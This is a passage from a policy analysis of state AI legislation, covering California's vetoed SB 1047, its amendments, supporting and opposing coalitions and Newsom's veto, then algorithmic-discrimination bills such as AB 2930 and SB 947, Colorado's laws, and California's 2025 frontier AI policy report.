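Congress discussed licences for AI developers but passed nothing, while California's legislature passed a bill to regulate them. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced the bill, SB 1047, in February 2024. The Senate approved it by 32 votes to 1 in May and the Assembly by 49 to 15 in August, as Wiener's office announced in *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

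In California, a bill's sponsors are the outside organisations that propose it or lead the lobbying for it. SB 1047 had three: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a safety group; Economic Security California Action, a public-interest ally; and Encode Justice, which had roots in both the ethics and safety communities. None was an AI ethics group, and the bill was mostly about catastrophic risk.

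### What developers would have had to do

The duties in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), the final text, applied to *covered models*. These were models whose training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at average cloud-computing prices. A model had to exceed both limits, which together imply a price of

$100,000,000 ÷ 10^26 operations = $1 per 10^18 operations.

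If that price had halved, a developer could have used almost 2 × 10^26 operations and still been exempt. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the operations threshold, but only legislators could have changed the $100 million threshold, except for inflation adjustments. In June 2024 the most advanced models had used about a tenth of the operations threshold, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), so the bill was aimed at models that did not exist yet.

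Developers had to guard against *critical harms*, which the bill defined as:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
- harm on the same scale from a model that acts with little human oversight and does something that would be a crime if a person did it intentionally or recklessly
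- other threats to public safety of comparable severity.

The bill's definition of "critical harm" excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. A biased hiring tool or a fake nude image was far outside the definition, which is the main reason the bill addressed so few of the ethics groups' concerns.

Before training a covered model, the developer had to secure it against theft and misuse, and be able to shut it down. The developer also had to write a safety and security protocol explaining how it would test for critical harms and when it would order a shutdown. Before releasing the model, it had to run the tests, keep the results in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, and add safeguards. It could not release a model that still posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

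The developer's duties would continue after it released a model. An independent auditor would check its compliance every year from 2026, and a senior executive would sign an annual statement to the Attorney General. The developer would have 72 hours to report a safety incident, such as the theft of a model. It would also have to publish its protocol and audit reports, though it could black out trade secrets and anything that endangered the public. Companies renting out enough computing power to train a covered model would have to record who their customers were and what those customers were doing.

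SB 1047 let developers decide for themselves whether the remaining risk was reasonable, without requiring a licence, and made them answer to the Attorney General and the courts if they got that wrong. Raji's 2023 objection that licences would entrench the largest companies therefore applies less strongly to SB 1047 than to the schemes Congress was discussing.

The fines depended on the cost of the computing power used in training. If that cost was $200 million, the fine could be up to $20 million for a first violation and up to $60 million for each later one, but only if the violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. The Attorney General could also sue for damages or ask a court to stop a violation.

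Employees could report a breach of these duties to the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner. They could also report any model they reasonably believed posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if their employer had broken no law. Assembly members strengthened these protections after current and former staff of OpenAI and Google demanded them in an open letter, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill*. The article also mentions a 2021 protest by Google employees over the firing of Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who had led the company's Ethical AI team.

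Ethics and safety groups both had reasons to want whistleblowers protected, but SB 1047's new protections would have covered only reports about critical harms or breaches of the bill's own duties. An engineer who wanted to tell the Attorney General that a model discriminated against black patients would have had to rely on existing law.

The last part of the bill proposed CalCompute, a public cloud-computing service for academics and start-ups that can't afford to train large models. A 14-member group would plan it, including ethicists, consumer advocates, and people from universities and unions.

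### What the August amendments removed

Wiener rewrote much of the bill in mid-August, after talks with companies, academics and open-source developers. Calvin, then senior policy counsel at the CAIS Action Fund, describes the changes for the group in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*.

| | June 2024 | After the August amendments |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | "Reasonable assurance" that a model poses no unreasonable risk | "Reasonable care" to avoid such a risk |
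| Regulator | New Frontier Model Division, under a board of five | No division; an existing agency writes the rules, and a board of nine approves them |
| Compliance filings | Certified under penalty of perjury | Signed statements, with no new criminal liability |
| Fines | Possible without harm | Only after harm or an imminent threat |
| Audits | From 2028 | From 2026, with published reports |
| Prices | Developers and cloud companies must publish uniform prices | No rule |
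| CalCompute | Consultants commissioned to create it | A group plans it, if the state pays for the planning |

Most of these changes made the bill easier on developers, though the earlier audits and published reports made it stricter. "Reasonable care" is the usual standard in American negligence law, so a court would ask what a sensible developer would have done, not whether the developer could offer an assurance about a system that nobody fully understands.

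The price rule mattered most to Economic Security California Action. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), an analysis for an April hearing, records the group's argument that Amazon, Google and Microsoft controlled access to both cloud computing and large models, and could favour some customers over others. AI Now has long campaigned against this kind of concentration. Wiener dropped the rule after start-ups and larger companies warned of unintended consequences. He also turned CalCompute from a project into a plan. These changes left the final bill more narrowly focused on safety than the version Economic Security California Action had first sponsored, but the group remained a sponsor.

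### Reading the registers

About a dozen of the 39 supporters in the Assembly committee's June register were safety organisations, including Redwood Research, The Future Society, and student groups at Harvard and MIT. Most of the others were start-ups and investors, some of them little known. Only a handful were public-interest allies: Economic Security California Action, SEIU California, Indivisible CA StateStrong and the Latino Community Foundation. The only ethics groups in the register were the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) and Oakland Privacy, a local anti-surveillance group. Both registered "support if amended".

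A single committee's list of supporters can be misleading. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), the state's Iron Workers and the AI company Imbue are on the Senate committee's April list of supporters but not on this one from June. All three continued to support the bill. The sponsors counted the Iron Workers and Imbue as supporters in September, and FLI's director condemned the veto. They are probably missing from the June list only because they did not send the second committee a letter.

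AI Now and DAIR are on neither list, but AI Now's managing director, Sarah Myers West, commented to ABC News on a landmark California measure that was almost certainly SB 1047. She praised its focus on "mitigating harms before they go into the market", but added that it left many current risks unaddressed, such as bias in algorithms that set workers' pay or decide who gets health care. Her praise was consistent with AI Now's brief on general-purpose AI from the year before, in which it also called for scrutiny of models before anyone used them. She did not describe the bill as a distraction or allude to the fight over longtermism.

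### The Electronic Frontier Foundation's conditions

EFF came closer to calling it one. In its letter to the Senate committee of 26 March, EFF (2024) wrote that focusing on long-term catastrophes "pulls attention away from AI-enabled harms that are directly before us". It agreed that developers should assess the risks of their systems, and it liked CalCompute as a counterweight to private companies. Most of the letter was about the drafting and about civil liberties:

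- Vague terms: nobody could tell what counted as a "sustained sequence" of "unsafe behavior", or who would decide which other threats were as severe as the ones on the list. Only the richest companies might be able to work out how to comply.
- Criminal penalties: a developer could face them for certifying a model as safe and turning out to be wrong.
- Privacy: cloud companies would have to keep customers' details for seven years and hand them to the state on request.
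- Government control: the state might be able to demand the shutdown of models that people were using lawfully.

EFF also drew on an argument by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that safety is not a property of a model. For example, the text of a phishing email may look ordinary because the malicious part is in an attachment, which the model doesn't have access to. A developer can therefore stop the model from writing such emails only by stopping it from writing emails at all. This is a good argument about phishing, but it is weaker for the harms in SB 1047. Step-by-step instructions for making a nerve agent are dangerous whoever asks for them, and a model can refuse to give them and still be useful for office work.

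The register lists EFF as "support if amended", but EFF liked only one part of the bill and wanted most of the rest removed. It asked for the bill "to focus on the creation of CalCompute", which would have meant dropping the safety rules that the bill existed to create. Counting EFF as a supporter because of the register entry therefore misreads its position.

EFF's listed position had not changed by June. Legislators addressed some of its complaints. By June they had removed the phrase about a sustained sequence of unsafe behaviour, and in August they removed the penalty of perjury. But they kept the record-keeping rule for cloud companies and reduced CalCompute, which EFF wanted kept and fully funded, to a plan that depended on a future budget. The sponsors did not name EFF in their list of supporters in September, though that list was only a selection.

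Anthropic, which had also made its support conditional, was much more successful. Wiener agreed to abolish the Frontier Model Division, one of several changes the company requested. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then wrote that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs". Wiener had reason to bargain with Anthropic because Google, Meta and OpenAI all opposed the bill, which made acceptance by a company that would have to obey it valuable to him. EFF had no such leverage, and meeting its conditions would have meant giving up the core of the bill.

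### How the coalition widened

By September the bill had supporters who had never shown much interest in catastrophic risk. *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), by the bill's sponsors, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, lists SEIU, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the food workers' union UFCW, the California Federation of Labor Unions, the National Organization for Women and ParentsTogether, along with more than 120 employees of the leading AI companies. The sponsors also claimed the support of 77% of California voters, though poll results on a bill that few people have read depend heavily on how the pollster describes it.

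The Verge's *Actors union and women's groups push Gavin Newsom* describes letters to the governor from three of the new supporters. SAG-AFTRA wrote about bioweapons and attacks on infrastructure, as the sponsors did, but also about harms AI had already done to its members, including deepfake pornography and the theft of their likenesses. The union called the bill "a measured first step". More than 120 actors and producers sent a separate letter, according to the National Organization for Women's *Hollywood A-listers are joining the fight over a California AI bill*.

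NOW argued that the dangers AI experts warned about would fall hardest on vulnerable groups, including women. Its president, Christian Nunes, told The Verge that she saw the bill as part of a wider effort to hold Big Tech accountable. Fund Her, a political action committee that helps elect progressive women, compared AI to social media, which legislators had not regulated until the damage to children was hard to undo.

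SB 1047 would not have directly addressed deepfakes or stolen likenesses. But SAG-AFTRA was also backing a bill on digital replicas, which was awaiting Newsom's decision at the same time, so the union could support the safety groups' work on future harms without neglecting its members' current problems. It could treat SB 1047 as one of several ways to hold technology companies responsible for their products. NOW had likewise supported bans on sexual deepfakes.

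SEIU's California council was already listed as a supporter in the June register, before the campaign reached Hollywood. The CalCompute section offered unions a few things, including seats in the planning group and a requirement to consider using public-sector workers to run the service. These provisions may have helped win SEIU's support, but they seem minor for such a large union, and a general distrust of technology companies is at least as likely an explanation.

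The supporter closest to the ethics camp was Accountable Tech, which campaigns against the power of large technology companies. Accountable Tech (2024) welcomed the Assembly vote and the bill's "common sense safety guidelines", and more than 7,000 people signed its petition. The group disliked Big Tech for much the same reasons as AI Now but still campaigned for a safety bill.

Opponents also used the safety groups' funding against them, as critics had in Washington. Garry Tan, the head of the start-up incubator Y Combinator, responded to a list of supporters connected to effective altruism by writing "EA just doing EA things", according to Fortune (2024). Some of those supporters had received money from Jaan Tallinn. The attack was easier to make in June than in September, when the bill's supporters included the actors and the service workers, who were unlikely to be seen as effective altruists.

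### The open-model objection

The developer of a closed model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, keeps the model on its own servers and can monitor how people use it. Anyone can download an *open model* and run it privately or fine-tune it, and the developer can't recall it. Open models are valuable to small companies and academics, but they make it much harder to promise that nobody will use a model to do harm.

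Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face (2024) wrote to Wiener about this problem on 8 August, a week before his amendments. Mozilla had signed the 2023 brief by AI Now and DAIR. Hugging Face later argued, during the drafting of the EU code, that a compulsory list of catastrophic risks would crowd out better-documented harms. EleutherAI is a research group that builds open models. All three supported CalCompute and said they favoured effective regulation.

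They compared an open model to a word processor. They argued that its maker can't give a reasonable assurance that nobody will use it to write a ransom note, and would have to spy on users to even try to control what they write. They also wanted a clearer definition of "reasonable assurance", limits on the Frontier Model Division's power to decide which models the law covered, and a broader definition of open-source AI. They added that outsiders can inspect open models more easily than closed ones, which helps researchers find civil rights violations.

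The August amendments dealt with several of these points. They changed the standard to reasonable care and removed the Frontier Model Division. Anyone who spent less than $10 million fine-tuning a covered model would have no duties under the bill. The shutdown rule already applied only to copies the developer controlled, so a company would not have had to build a kill switch into a model that people had downloaded.

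The central difficulty remained that developers had to consider, before releasing a model, how others might alter it. For example, a stranger might spend $5,000 on fine-tuning a covered model so that it no longer refused to help with biological weapons. The stranger would have no duties under the bill, but if the altered model would pose an unreasonable risk, the developer could not release the original in a form that made the change possible. The final text's definition of a derivative is also badly drafted. Read literally, it includes fine-tuned copies only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, which leaves out the cheap changes that matter most. But other clauses required developers to plan for people removing a model's safeguards.

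Whether this is a flaw depends on what the largest open models can do. If they can't help with mass killing, a careful developer would test and release them, and the bill would require some paperwork. If they can, the bill would stop the release, which its supporters would say was its purpose. The word-processor comparison depends on the models being unable to help, because a word processor adds nothing to a criminal's abilities. The bill's exemption for information that an ordinary person could find elsewhere was based on much the same idea.

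Mozilla and its co-signatories had a stronger point about uncertainty. A developer that can't tell how a court will judge "reasonable" may keep its model closed, which hurts everyone who depends on open models, including the researchers who check them for bias. The AI Alliance's *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047* is harsher, calling the requirements technically infeasible and arguing that they would narrow access to the most advanced AI. Ion Stoica, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-founded the AI company Databricks, told The Markup that if the bill passed, foreign open models, probably Chinese, would overtake American ones within a year.

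Fortune also lists Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun among the well-known researchers who opposed the bill, while Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported it. The bluntest claim that the dangers were imaginary came from a trade association, the Chamber of Progress. In *SB 1047 passes amidst growing chorus of opposition*, the group's policy director, Todd O'Boyle, called the bill a product of "science fiction fantasies" and told lawmakers to focus on "real-life bad actors and harms".

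### The veto, and whose argument it was

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting. But he objected that the bill covered only the most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also faulted the bill for ignoring whether a system was used in "high-risk environments", made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. He wanted regulation to be based on evidence about how AI systems were developing.

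An ethics group could have made that last complaint. Myers West had named pay and health care as areas where AI was already making important decisions about people, and AlgorithmWatch had argued in Europe in 2023 that a model's size is a poor guide to its effect on society. But ethics groups had generally wanted rules on uses as well as duties on developers. AlgorithmWatch wanted duties on all providers of general-purpose models, whereas Newsom started from much the same premise and blocked duties on the few providers the bill covered.

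Industry lobbyists had used the argument the same way Newsom did. Google made it in Brussels in 2023, and the California Chamber of Commerce in Sacramento in June 2024. A month later Daniel Jeffries, the chief executive of the start-up Kentaurus AI, told Fortune that practical legislation should deal with "use cases" such as self-driving cars and voice-cloning scams. The Chamber of Progress and seven other organisations then asked Newsom for a veto. His veto message doesn't cite any of them, and he may have reached the same view by himself. In May he had warned legislators at a symposium on generative AI not to "chase a shiny object". Still, if he borrowed the argument from anyone, the business groups are the more likely source.

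There is some evidence that he meant it. He wrote that in the previous 30 days he had signed more than a dozen bills on specific, known AI risks. AB 2930, that session's bill on automated decisions in areas such as hiring, would have been a better test, but it never reached him.

The argument also fits SB 1047 badly. Where a company deploys a system matters for discrimination, since a model ranking job applicants can do harm that it can't do suggesting recipes. It matters much less for the harms the bill addressed. A terrorist could get help with a pathogen from a general chatbot that nobody had deployed in a "high-risk environment", or from a stolen copy that nobody had deployed at all. Newsom complained that the bill applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system, but its duties fell on the model's developer, so a shop using a covered model to answer customers'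 emails would have had none.

His point about small models was stronger. The $100 million threshold would have exempted a cheap model designed for biology, however dangerous, and the state agency could not have changed that. But this is a reason to add rules for such models, not to leave the largest ones without any. The bill also would not have prevented rules on how AI is used, because its duties added to those in other laws.

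Wiener and the sponsors gave little weight to these points in their replies. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action published the replies together on the day of the veto. Wiener said that Newsom had criticised the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough, and that he would have welcomed such objections while there was still time to amend the bill. He called any suggestion that it lacked an empirical basis "patently absurd". Calvin called the veto a gamble with public safety. Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action blamed the influence of a rich industry that wanted to stay unregulated, and Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice worried about the world that young people would inherit.

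In their replies, Olle talked about corporate power and Calvin about catastrophe, the same difference as in the sponsors' reasons for backing the bill. FLI's director, Aguirre (2024), combined the two, saying that the bill would have held the largest companies to safety promises they had already made, and that their "furious lobbying" showed they wanted to be "accountable to no one". None of them addressed Newsom's complaint about high-risk uses. Doing so would have let them point out that rules on hiring algorithms and rules on frontier models can coexist, which was their best argument for winning over the ethics groups.

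After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts to propose a framework for regulating frontier models, according to *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of SB 53. Wiener tried again with that bill the following year.

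## Algorithmic discrimination bills in Colorado and California

Newsom had criticised SB 1047 for ignoring where companies use AI. Legislators in Colorado and California were already working on bills that addressed this, covering software that helps decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. Civil-rights groups, unions and digital-rights groups did most of the lobbying for the California bills. The safety groups that had backed SB 1047 do not appear in the registers.

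### A rejected job applicant

California's AB 2930, which Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced in 2024, shows how such a law works. It covered AI tools that make a *consequential decision*, meaning one with a legal or similarly significant effect on someone's life, such as whether they get a job. It also covered tools that are a substantial factor in such a decision, meaning they could change the outcome. The duties below come from the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the June text, *AB 2930 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2024).

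Suppose a woman applies for a warehouse job at a retailer with 400 employees. The retailer has bought software that scores applications out of 100 and rejects everyone below 60.

Before selling the software, its developer would have had to carry out an *impact assessment*, and repeat it every year. The assessment would describe the software's purpose, its data and how the developer had tested it, and analyse the risk of discrimination. The retailer could rely on the developer's assessment if it had the right documents, used the software as intended and didn't substantially modify it. Say the tests show that 60% of men pass but only 36% of women. The women's pass rate as a share of the men's is

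36% ÷ 60% = 0.6.

AB 2930 set no numerical limit, but US employment regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. If an assessment found a reasonable risk of discrimination, the developer could not sell the software, and the retailer could not use it, until they had reduced the risk.

The retailer would also have had to notify the applicant before the software scored her, explaining what the software measured and how, and summarising the latest impact assessment. Because the software rejected people without human involvement, she could have asked for a different selection process, and the retailer would have had to agree if that was technically feasible. If a manager had made the final decision, the retailer could have refused her request.

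Under California's AB 2930, a retailer that rejected a job applicant based on a software score would have had to give her the main reasons, explain the software's role and let her correct any wrong data, such as a three-year employment gap created by a misread date. The bill had no separate right of appeal, but Colorado's 2024 law did, with human review where technically feasible.

An applicant could not sue under AB 2930 but could still use existing discrimination law. California's Civil Rights Department could investigate, and public prosecutors could seek $25,000 for each violation involving discrimination after giving the company 45 days to fix the problem.

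Software like this might have cost only $50,000 to train, far below SB 1047's $100 million threshold, and still reject thousands of women.

### Colorado's law and its replacement

Governor Jared Polis signed Colorado's SB 24-205, the first comprehensive state law on algorithmic discrimination, on 17 May 2024. It required developers and the companies using their tools to take reasonable care to protect people from such discrimination. California's bill AB 2930 shared many of its provisions.

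The law was due to take effect on 1 February 2026, but legislators postponed it to 30 June. Elon Musk's xAI sued to challenge it in April, and enforcement was still suspended in October, according to Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*. Colorado had already repealed the 2024 law on 14 May and replaced it with SB 26-189, according to LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026).

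The new law keeps much of what would help the rejected applicant. *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes its main terms. The employer must tell her in advance that it uses the software. If it rejects her, it has 30 days to explain the decision and the software's role, and to tell her how to ask for "meaningful human review". She can also correct wrong data. *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026) reports that banks must do much the same for customers, including showing them all the data that AI used to refuse a loan.

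But the duties that 葉 lists don't include an impact assessment or reasonable care to prevent discrimination. This is a serious loss, because an explanation of one rejection can't reveal a pattern. The applicant may learn that the software marked her down for a gap in employment, but not that it passes 60% of men and 36% of women. The new law seems to leave comparing the groups to whoever brings a discrimination case. PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) describes the change as a shift of focus from the technology to its real-world outcomes. That description is generous, because the law no longer requires companies to check those outcomes in advance.

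Enforcement is also fairly gentle. Individuals can't sue under the new law, and until 2030 companies have 60 days to correct a violation unless it was knowing or repeated. The attorney general has said he will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust. The US Chamber of Commerce objected that this promise doesn't bind him, and asked for at least 12 months between the final rules and the duties they impose (Crenshaw, 2026, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*).

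The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Colorado was the first state to pass a broad law on algorithmic discrimination, but as of December 2026 no employer there has had to comply with one.

### Who backed AB 2930

Bauer-Kahan based AB 2930 on AB 331, her 2023 bill that would have let individuals sue. AB 331 died in committee, and she omitted individuals' right to sue from AB 2930.

In April 2024 the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed only three supporters of AB 2930: Microsoft, the human-resources software company Workday, and Secure Justice, a local advocacy group. Another 16 organisations, mostly rights groups and unions, would support the bill only if it was amended. They feared that an employer could escape the law by having a human rubber-stamp the software's decisions, and they wanted independent auditors because the bill let companies assess themselves.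 Safety groups were asking for independent audits of frontier models in the same session, so they could have supported this demand without knowing much about hiring.

Bauer-Kahan tightened the definitions, which helped win over Consumer Reports and others. By July, the California Senate Judiciary Committee had listed 13 supporters and 26 opponents, none of them safety groups. Nearly all the supporters were civil-rights, legal-aid, consumer and digital-rights groups, while the opponents were mostly from finance, insurance and health care.

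The coalitions listed in these registers overlapped little with those in the June register for SB 1047 from the staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

| Organisation | AB 2930 | SB 1047 |
|---|---|---|
| Economic Security California Action | Support if amended in April, support in July | Support (co-sponsor) |
| SEIU California | Support if amended in April | Support |
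| Oakland Privacy | Support if amended in April | Support if amended |
| EFF | Opposition | Support if amended |
| California Chamber of Commerce | Opposition in April | Opposition |
| CAIS Action Fund, Encode Justice, The Future Society | Not listed in July | Support |

The two bills had mostly different supporters but many of the same opponents, including the Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Chamber of Progress. Economic Security California Action was the only organisation to register full support for both bills, though SEIU California came close.

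The ethics side was divided over AB 2930. EFF called it a "one-size-fits-all" answer to a problem that depends heavily on context, and ACLU California Action also opposed the bill by July. Consumer Watchdog, a public-interest ally, had sent a letter supporting SB 1047 but was wary of AB 2930. Its *Key AI and Data Privacy Bills Move Through CA Legislature* points out that Workday had circulated a confidential model bill to legislators in several states, and that an early version of AB 2930 contained similar wording. That version covered only tools "specifically developed and marketed" for important decisions, so a company could have argued that its general-purpose product was exempt. Bauer-Kahan later removed the phrase. The state's privacy agency also hesitated to support the bill, according to Consumer Watchdog's *CA AI Bills Get Watered Down As They Move to Senate Floor*.

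Ethics groups disagreed about AB 2930, so a safety group that wanted to follow their lead would have received conflicting advice. This helps explain safety groups' silence on that bill, but not their silence on later bills where the ethics groups agreed.

AB 2930 never got a final vote. The Senate moved AB 2930 to the inactive file at Senator Thomas Umberg's request on 31 August, the same week SB 1047 passed the Assembly, according to CalMatters' *AB 2930* (2024). Bauer-Kahan's next attempt, AB 1018, was also in the inactive file at the end of the 2025 session, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *2025 Legislative Bill Summary* (2025).

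### SB 7 and SB 947

In 2025, Senator Jerry McNerney introduced a narrower bill, SB 7, which dealt only with automated decisions at work. Newsom had seemed to want this kind of law when he vetoed SB 1047, but he vetoed SB 7 too, on 13 October. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947 (McNerney)* (2026) reproduces his message. Newsom agreed that these systems can harm workers, but he objected to "unfocused notification requirements" that applied to "even the most innocuous tools". He also opposed a ban on using customer ratings as the main data for decisions about workers, because ratings can help employers reward good work.

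McNerney returned in 2026 with SB 947, and Newsom signed it on 30 September. The law bars employers from disciplining or dismissing a worker based solely on an automated system's output. If an employer relies primarily on that output, a human must corroborate the decision with other relevant information, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). Maxwell (2026), in *Newsom Sticks It to Trump, Signs ‘No Robo Bosses Act’ and Several*, calls this the first such ban in the country.

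The harm SB 947 addresses doesn't require advanced AI. *SB 947 (McNerney)* (2026), an April analysis by the California Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee, recounts the case of a Los Angeles contractor whose manager had failed to renew his contract in a new computer system. The system treated him as a former employee, cancelled his pass and logins, and had him escorted from the building. His bosses took three weeks to find out why.

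McNerney made concessions to advance the bill. He dropped the ban on relying mainly on customer ratings and limited human review to cases where the employer relies primarily on the software. By June, the bill also no longer allowed workers to bring their own lawsuits, as the April version had. Unlike SB 7, it did not require employers to tell job applicants about the software, so it would not help the woman with the score of 52.

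Newsom had a political reason to sign. *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (Johnson, 2026) reports that unions had told him his decisions on nine AI bills would affect their support if he ran for president, and that he signed seven. No ethics or safety group could have made a comparable threat.

The April register for SB 947 lists 27 supporters, mostly unions but also EFF, Oakland Privacy and TechEquity. The opponents are mainly businesses and local governments. Neither side includes a known safety group. The June register lists only five supporters and omits EFF, even though the same document quotes a letter of support that EFF had signed. A safety group could have been omitted in the same way, but probably not from every list. The count covers only AB 2930 and SB 947, and other groups may have taken part in the fights over SB 7 and Colorado's laws.

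### Why the safety groups were absent

No safety group appears to have explained publicly why it stayed out. The innocent explanation is that these groups specialise, which also accounted for much of their silence on the EU's surveillance bans. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection alone received 96 bills in 2024, according to its *2023-24 Legislative Bill Summary* (2024), and a small nonprofit can't work on all of them.

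The registers fit this explanation quite well, because the absence was mutual. Twelve of AB 2930's 13 supporters in July, including Legal Aid at Work, are missing from the SB 1047 register, but their absence doesn't imply that they are indifferent to mass casualties. AI Now and DAIR are also missing from the July register for AB 2930 and the April register for SB 947, although discrimination and workers' rights are central to their work.

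A safety group that dismissed concerns about bias might tell legislators that it was a minor problem, or oppose a discrimination bill to leave more time for its own. The committee analyses record nothing like this. Private evidence, such as a refusal to sign a letter that someone else had already written, would be more telling.

The CAIS Action Fund and Encode Justice, which sponsored SB 1047, also had a tactical reason to help Bauer-Kahan. She chaired the committee that heard SB 1047 in June 2024, and her staff wrote in their analysis that its requirements were the "bare minimum" Californians should expect. The two groups almost certainly knew about Bauer-Kahan's own bill, and a letter supporting it would have been an easy way to build goodwill with its backers.

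Complaints from the ethics side were scarce too. The clearest came in March 2024, when EFF said in a letter that SB 1047 drew attention away from present harms. But EFF then opposed AB 2930, the main bill on those harms, so it was not simply asking legislators to take up that bill instead. Otherwise, Consumer Reports, Equal Rights Advocates and the Greenlining Institute came closest to a complaint. In their joint letter supporting AB 2930, they reminded senators that automated decision tools had "long existed in our communities" before generative AI, but they did not mention SB 1047.

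Encode Justice's absence is the hardest to explain innocently. The CAIS Action Fund was set up to work on catastrophic risk, but Encode began as a campaign against biased algorithms in the justice system, and AB 2930 covered parts of that system. Co-sponsoring SB 1047 may have taken all the time its small staff had in 2024. But Encode is also missing from the April 2026 register for SB 947, so one busy session can't be the whole reason.

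## California's 2025 report on frontier AI policy

On the day he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom asked three scholars for advice on what California should do instead. The Office of Governor Gavin Newsom's *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (2024) lists them as Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; and Jennifer Chayes, dean of computing at the University of California, Berkeley. They published a draft report on 18 March 2025 and the final version on 17 June. Safety groups, rights groups and AI companies all praised the draft, which was unusual after the disputes of 2024.

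### The working group and its draft

SB 1047's supporters had reason to be wary of Li. She had written in August 2024 that the bill "will harm our budding AI ecosystem" (Fortune, 2024), and her AI start-up had raised $230 million. Yet the draft's principles were close to those of the vetoed bill, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*.

The report's other writers and reviewers came from several sides of the earlier disputes. Deborah Raji, who had warned in 2023 that licences would entrench the largest AI companies, was one of the writers. Reviewers of the draft included Yoshua Bengio, who had supported SB 1047; Ion Stoica, who had criticised it; and Arvind Narayanan, whose work EFF had cited against it.

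The group took comments until 8 April and received more than 60. Academics, businesses and civil-society organisations each sent at least a quarter of them. The group promised not to publish individual responses, so the only public comments are those that organisations released themselves.

### How much evidence to wait for

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) argued that legislators need not wait for a harm to happen before regulating it. Newsom had complained that SB 1047 was not based on an empirical analysis of AI, which could be taken to mean that they should wait. The report noted that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do enormous damage. It counted simulations, attempts to make a model misbehave, and the history of other industries as evidence, as well as observed harms.

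The working group accepted that the evidence on AI was thin. If legislators act early, their rules may be useless, but if they wait for proof, they may be too late to prevent harm. Bengio's international review had called this the "evidence dilemma". The group therefore recommended rules that produce evidence, such as compulsory disclosure and incident reports.

Following the same review, the group sorted risks by the strength of the evidence. The evidence was already strong for scams, sexual images made without consent, child sexual abuse material, bias, unreliable answers and privacy violations. It was growing but still unclear for large-scale job losses, AI-assisted hacking or biological attacks, and loss of human control. The first list roughly matches the ethics groups' concerns and the second the safety groups', but Bommasani and colleagues did not say which list mattered more.

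The report recommended that policymakers focus on *marginal risk*, the risk a model adds to what people can already do with older technology such as search engines. Suppose 3 out of 100 untrained people can produce a workable plan for a dangerous laboratory procedure using a search engine, and 12 can using an AI model. The marginal risk is the difference, 9 in 100. If only 3 succeed with the model, the marginal risk is zero, even if the model's answers look alarming.

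Both ethics and safety groups can use this test. It can expose an exaggerated claim about bioweapons or show whether a hiring tool discriminates more than the recruiters it replaces. But the result depends on the baseline. A company that compares each new model with last year's may find only a small increase in risk each time, even as the total risk keeps growing.

### The tobacco analogy

Bommasani and colleagues used the tobacco industry to show what can happen when companies keep their research to themselves. By the 1950s, studies had linked smoking to lung cancer, and the companies' own research confirmed the harm. One executive stated, "Doubt is our product," and the companies publicly stressed uncertainty and funded organisations that called for more studies.

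The first federal rule, in 1966, required only a warning on each packet that smoking "may be hazardous to your health". The companies had lobbied against anything stronger, including a South Dakota proposal for a skull and crossbones. The weak federal rules also overrode tougher state efforts. Lawsuits eventually exposed the deception, and under a 1998 settlement the companies had to pay an estimated $200 billion to $240 billion over 25 years.

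The working group concluded that the law should make companies share what they know about the risks of their products, because they know more about those risks than anyone else. It also concluded that somebody independent has to check what companies share, because they can distort it.

The group added that it was not accusing AI companies of having the tobacco companies' motives. Some commenters still thought the comparison unfair, because AI companies already publish safety reports voluntarily. The Transparency Coalition's *California's AI Working Group Report is good* endorses it.

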